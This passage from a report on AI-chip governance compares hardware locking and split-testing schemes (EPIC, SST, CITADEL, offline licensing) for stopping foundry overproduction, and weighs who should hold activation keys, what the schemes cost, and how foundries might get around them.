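With EPIC, the foundry obtains 1,000 keys so it can test every die. It finds 750 good dies but reports only 700, delivers those and keeps the other 50, which are already unlocked.

With SST, the foundry has to persuade the designer that 50 good dies failed, which it can do by altering their test responses. The designer then declares 700 dies good and issues 700 final keys. The foundry can't unlock the other 50 because each has its own random number, so none of the 700 keys will work on it.

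With SST, the designer can't distinguish a faulty die from a good one whose responses the foundry has altered, so Tehranipoor's claim that the designer learns exactly how many chips pass and fail is slightly too strong. But the designer doesn't need the true yield. Each working chip uses up one key, so the designer only has to compare the number of keys it issued with the number of chips it received.

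The foundry could try other ways to activate the 701st chip. If it made the chip on a secret wafer, it could submit it for testing as part of the order, but the designer would see one die too many. It could send one die's responses with another die's random number, but they wouldn't match what the designer expects. It could also claim that some chips broke after activation and ask for replacement keys. A designer who agreed without seeing the broken chips would make the same mistake as an inspector who doesn't count rejected dies.

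The 50 locked dies remain a risk even if nobody can use them today. A foundry could store them for years, as Huawei stored its dies from TSMC, and a single successful attack on the lock might turn the whole stock into working chips. An overseer would still want to see them destroyed.

### The cost in area and test time

Rahman and colleagues calculate that SST would take up 0.022 percent of the area of a chip with 10 million gates if the lock has 1,024 gates in the signal paths, and 0.032 percent if it has 10,240.

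These figures look too low. The larger lock has 9,216 more gates, but the reported difference of 0.01 percentage points accounts for only about 1,000 gates of average size. The numbers may be fractions mislabelled as percentages, in which case the true overhead would be about 2 to 3 percent.

Even the higher figure would matter little for an AI chip, because the lock doesn't have to grow in proportion to the chip. At 3.2 percent of 10 million gates, the lock would take up as much area as 320,000 gates. If each gate takes four transistors, that is about 1.3 million, or less than 0.003 percent of a chip with 50 billion transistors.

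The lock might also need to be larger because an AI chip has many identical processing units and can work without some of them, as the H100 does. Locking only a few units would therefore achieve little. Even so, a separate copy of the whole lock in each of the H100's 144 units would take up less than 1 percent of the chip.

Rahman and colleagues consider the added test time one of SST's most serious drawbacks, though they give no figure for it. The foundry, and later the packager, must pause testing on each die until a separate test key for that die arrives. On a cheap chip, that delay could cancel out the benefit of SST.

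The delay would add very little to the cost of an AI chip. At the tester cost Huang calculated for memory cards, a one-minute wait would add less than 40 cents. With a tester ten times as expensive, two such waits would add less than $8 per chip. An outage of the designer's server would be more serious, because it would stop testing at the foundry.

### The revised version

The 2014 follow-up removes most of the waiting. Each die encrypts its own random number with the designer's public key, so the foundry never learns the number and doesn't need a test key. The foundry tests all the dies on a wafer and sends the designer each die's identity number, encrypted random number and scrambled responses in one message. The designer replies with a list of the dies that passed.

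Before the second round of tests, the designer sends the packager a new random number that changes the scrambling. This stops a packager from skipping the tests and sending back the responses the foundry obtained. The designer then sends the final keys for all the chips that passed together.

Rahman and colleagues tested the scrambling by simulating 40 chips for each of two standard test circuits and measuring what share of the response bits changed. The ideal is 50 percent, because if almost none or almost all of the bits change, someone who sees the response can easily work out the original. With the fewest scrambling gates, the original SST changed 9 to 10 percent of the bits, while the revised version changed at least 29 percent. With the most gates, both came close to 50 percent.

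The revised version also blocks an attack that worked on the original, in which the factory feeds in a simple pattern, such as all zeros, and learns about the scrambling from the output. But the simulations cover only the scrambling of two small circuits, so they don't show how the scheme would perform on a production line against an opponent who has physical access to the chips.

### Defences in 2025 and 2026

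Researchers have published attacks that defeat many locking schemes. Plaza and Markov (2014) call one of their attacks "simple yet effective". Markov also co-wrote EPIC.

*Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (Raj, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) proposes CITADEL, a small security processor inside a larger chip. It uses an unclonable identity to counter overproduction and a lock to counter reverse engineering. After the chip leaves the factory, an online service keeps a record of its identity, unlocking keys and authorization status. CITADEL can keep parts of the chip inactive during start-up, so in principle the service could refuse to activate a chip each time it starts. The extra circuitry is small by the developers' own measurements, with each bit of the identity taking up the area of six simple gates.

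ICtoken, the shared ledger that could reject a clone with a duplicate identifier, can also carry activation keys. Balla and colleagues' scheme encrypts a chip's key so that only the current owner can read it. When the owner sells the chip, the owner encrypts the key again for the buyer, who can check it against an earlier record. Buyers therefore don't have to ask the designer for the key.

An entry takes up 714 bytes, so one entry for each of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count would need about 14 gigabytes, little enough to fit on a phone. Every update adds an entry, but storage isn't the obstacle to a registry of this kind. A more serious problem is that any owner can decrypt the key and give it to a buyer without recording the sale.

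Evidence on industry use is limited. In 2014, Guin and colleagues wrote that many of these techniques were not in production and needed more research. A decade later, Balla and colleagues wrote that some of the methods for preventing piracy had been used commercially, but named no company or product. They also called physically unclonable functions a "tried-and-tested technology".

Nvidia's two newest generations of AI chips can prove cryptographically that they are authentic, so at least one major designer already gives its chips secure identities. This doesn't show that the chips stay locked until Nvidia approves their test results, and it is unclear whether any maker of AI chips uses SST or something similar.

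### Who should hold the keys

These schemes usually assume that the designer is honest and the factory may not be. *An On-Chip Dynamically Obfuscated Wrapper for Protecting Supply Chain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a version of split testing that also allows for a dishonest designer who pirates other companies' circuit blocks. But it still protects the owners of designs. An overseer of AI chips has a different problem, because the designer and the factory may both want chips that nobody else knows about.

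If the designer alone holds the keys, it can stop a foundry from overproducing its chips, but it can also activate as many secret chips as it likes. This would have given an overseer little protection in the Huawei case, because Sophgo claimed to be the designer of the dies it ordered from TSMC and so would have received their test results and issued their keys.

A regulator that held the keys could refuse to activate more than an agreed number of chips, and its log of keys would also serve as a production count. But it wouldn't normally have the designer's test data, so it couldn't judge which dies work. If it issued keys before testing, it would face the same problem as a designer using EPIC.

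That problem is less serious for a regulator than for a designer, who loses money on every working chip the foundry hides. A regulator mainly needs a list of all the chips that could work. In the example above, the regulator would issue 1,000 keys and list 1,000 chips. After delivering 700, the foundry would have to hand over the other 300 for destruction, and the 50 it had kept would be missing from them. This requirement resembles the MIRI draft treaty's rule for defective chips.

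Choosing the regulator would be harder. If an American agency held the keys to all AI chips, it could decide how many China was allowed to activate, which China would be unlikely to accept. If a Chinese agency held the keys to Huawei's Ascend chips, other countries would have to trust its count of how many it had activated. Anyone who stole a regulator's private key might be able to activate an unlimited number of chips.

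Joint control would reduce these risks. The chip could have two separate locks, one controlled by the designer and one by the regulator, and work only when both were open. This is safer than splitting a single key in two, because whoever created the key would know all of it. An international agreement could add a third lock for a rival state. But each additional keyholder could stop production, by accident or to put pressure on the others.

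The table shows what each arrangement would stop, assuming that the locks hold.

| Type of chip | Designer holds the keys | Regulator holds the keys | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overproduced by the factory alone | Stopped with SST, but not with EPIC | Stopped if the factory must account for every activated die | Stopped |
| Extra chips the designer secretly wants | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
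| Out-of-specification | Stopped if the designer judges the tests | Stopped only if the regulator can judge the tests | Stopped if the designer judges the tests |
| Cloned | Stopped if the clone keeps the original lock | The same | The same |
| Falsely documented, with an order under another name | Not stopped | Stopped only if the regulator sees through the false name | The same |
| Recycled, remarked or tampered with after activation | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

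The result in the clone row depends on whether the copyist can remove the lock or replace the designer's public key with their own. The last row follows from using a single, permanent key. Once a chip receives it, the chip works for whoever owns it, so activation at the factory wouldn't stop smuggling either.

An overseer would also have to make sure that AI chips contained the locks. A designer that wanted secret chips could show the regulator a layout with a lock and send the foundry one without it. Foundries would have to compare each order with the approved layout, and someone would have to check that they did.

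### Keys and identities in proposals for AI chips

O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, adapt several of these ideas to AI governance. Their report, which draws on a 2024 workshop, proposes that each chip could have its own identity or keys for three purposes:

- A chip could sign measurements of how much computation it has done, so that an outsider could confirm which chip they came from.
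- Chips could check each other's identities before exchanging data, and refuse to connect to more than a set number of others. Only a trusted body, such as a regulator, could authorise a change to that limit.
- A chip could answer messages from servers in known places, which would estimate its location from how long the answers take.

To sign the measurements, the chip would generate a pair of keys, ideally in a dedicated security module. It would keep the private key secret and share the public key before anyone takes measurements. This doesn't settle who records the public key or at what stage of production, so a dishonest factory could exploit the same gap as in the registry proposals.

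Signed measurements and location checks are closer to passive metering, because they help an overseer only with chips it knows about. The limit on connections could also affect a secret chip if the chip started with a low limit and only the regulator could raise it, but the owner could still use the chip in a small group.

O'Gara and colleagues also describe a stronger measure, offline licensing, for cases where the risk is high or the user is untrusted. A chip would run only with a licence, a cryptographic key that a regulatory authority issues and that expires after a set amount of computation. A secret chip without a licence wouldn't work, wherever its owner hid it. Licensing could also stop a chip that had been smuggled or falsely reported as scrapped, but only after its current licence ran out.

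O'Gara and colleagues warn that the hardware may have to withstand physical attacks by governments, and they list protection against tampering as an open problem. They are mainly concerned with attacks on finished chips. If each chip has its own key, an attacker may have to break into them one at a time, whereas a foundry could change the masks once and remove the lock from every chip it made afterward.

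A similar attack on SST would reroute the circuit around the lock. Rahman and colleagues expect this to be prohibitively expensive, which may be true for ordinary chips. But 1,000 extra AI chips could be worth $20 million or more, and a government might not need the attack to pay for itself.

Even so, a lock would make it harder to produce chips secretly. To remove the lock, a foundry would have to alter the design and make new masks, which would leave the paper trail that Baker and colleagues' interviewee described, so inspectors could look for unexplained masks as well as missing dies.
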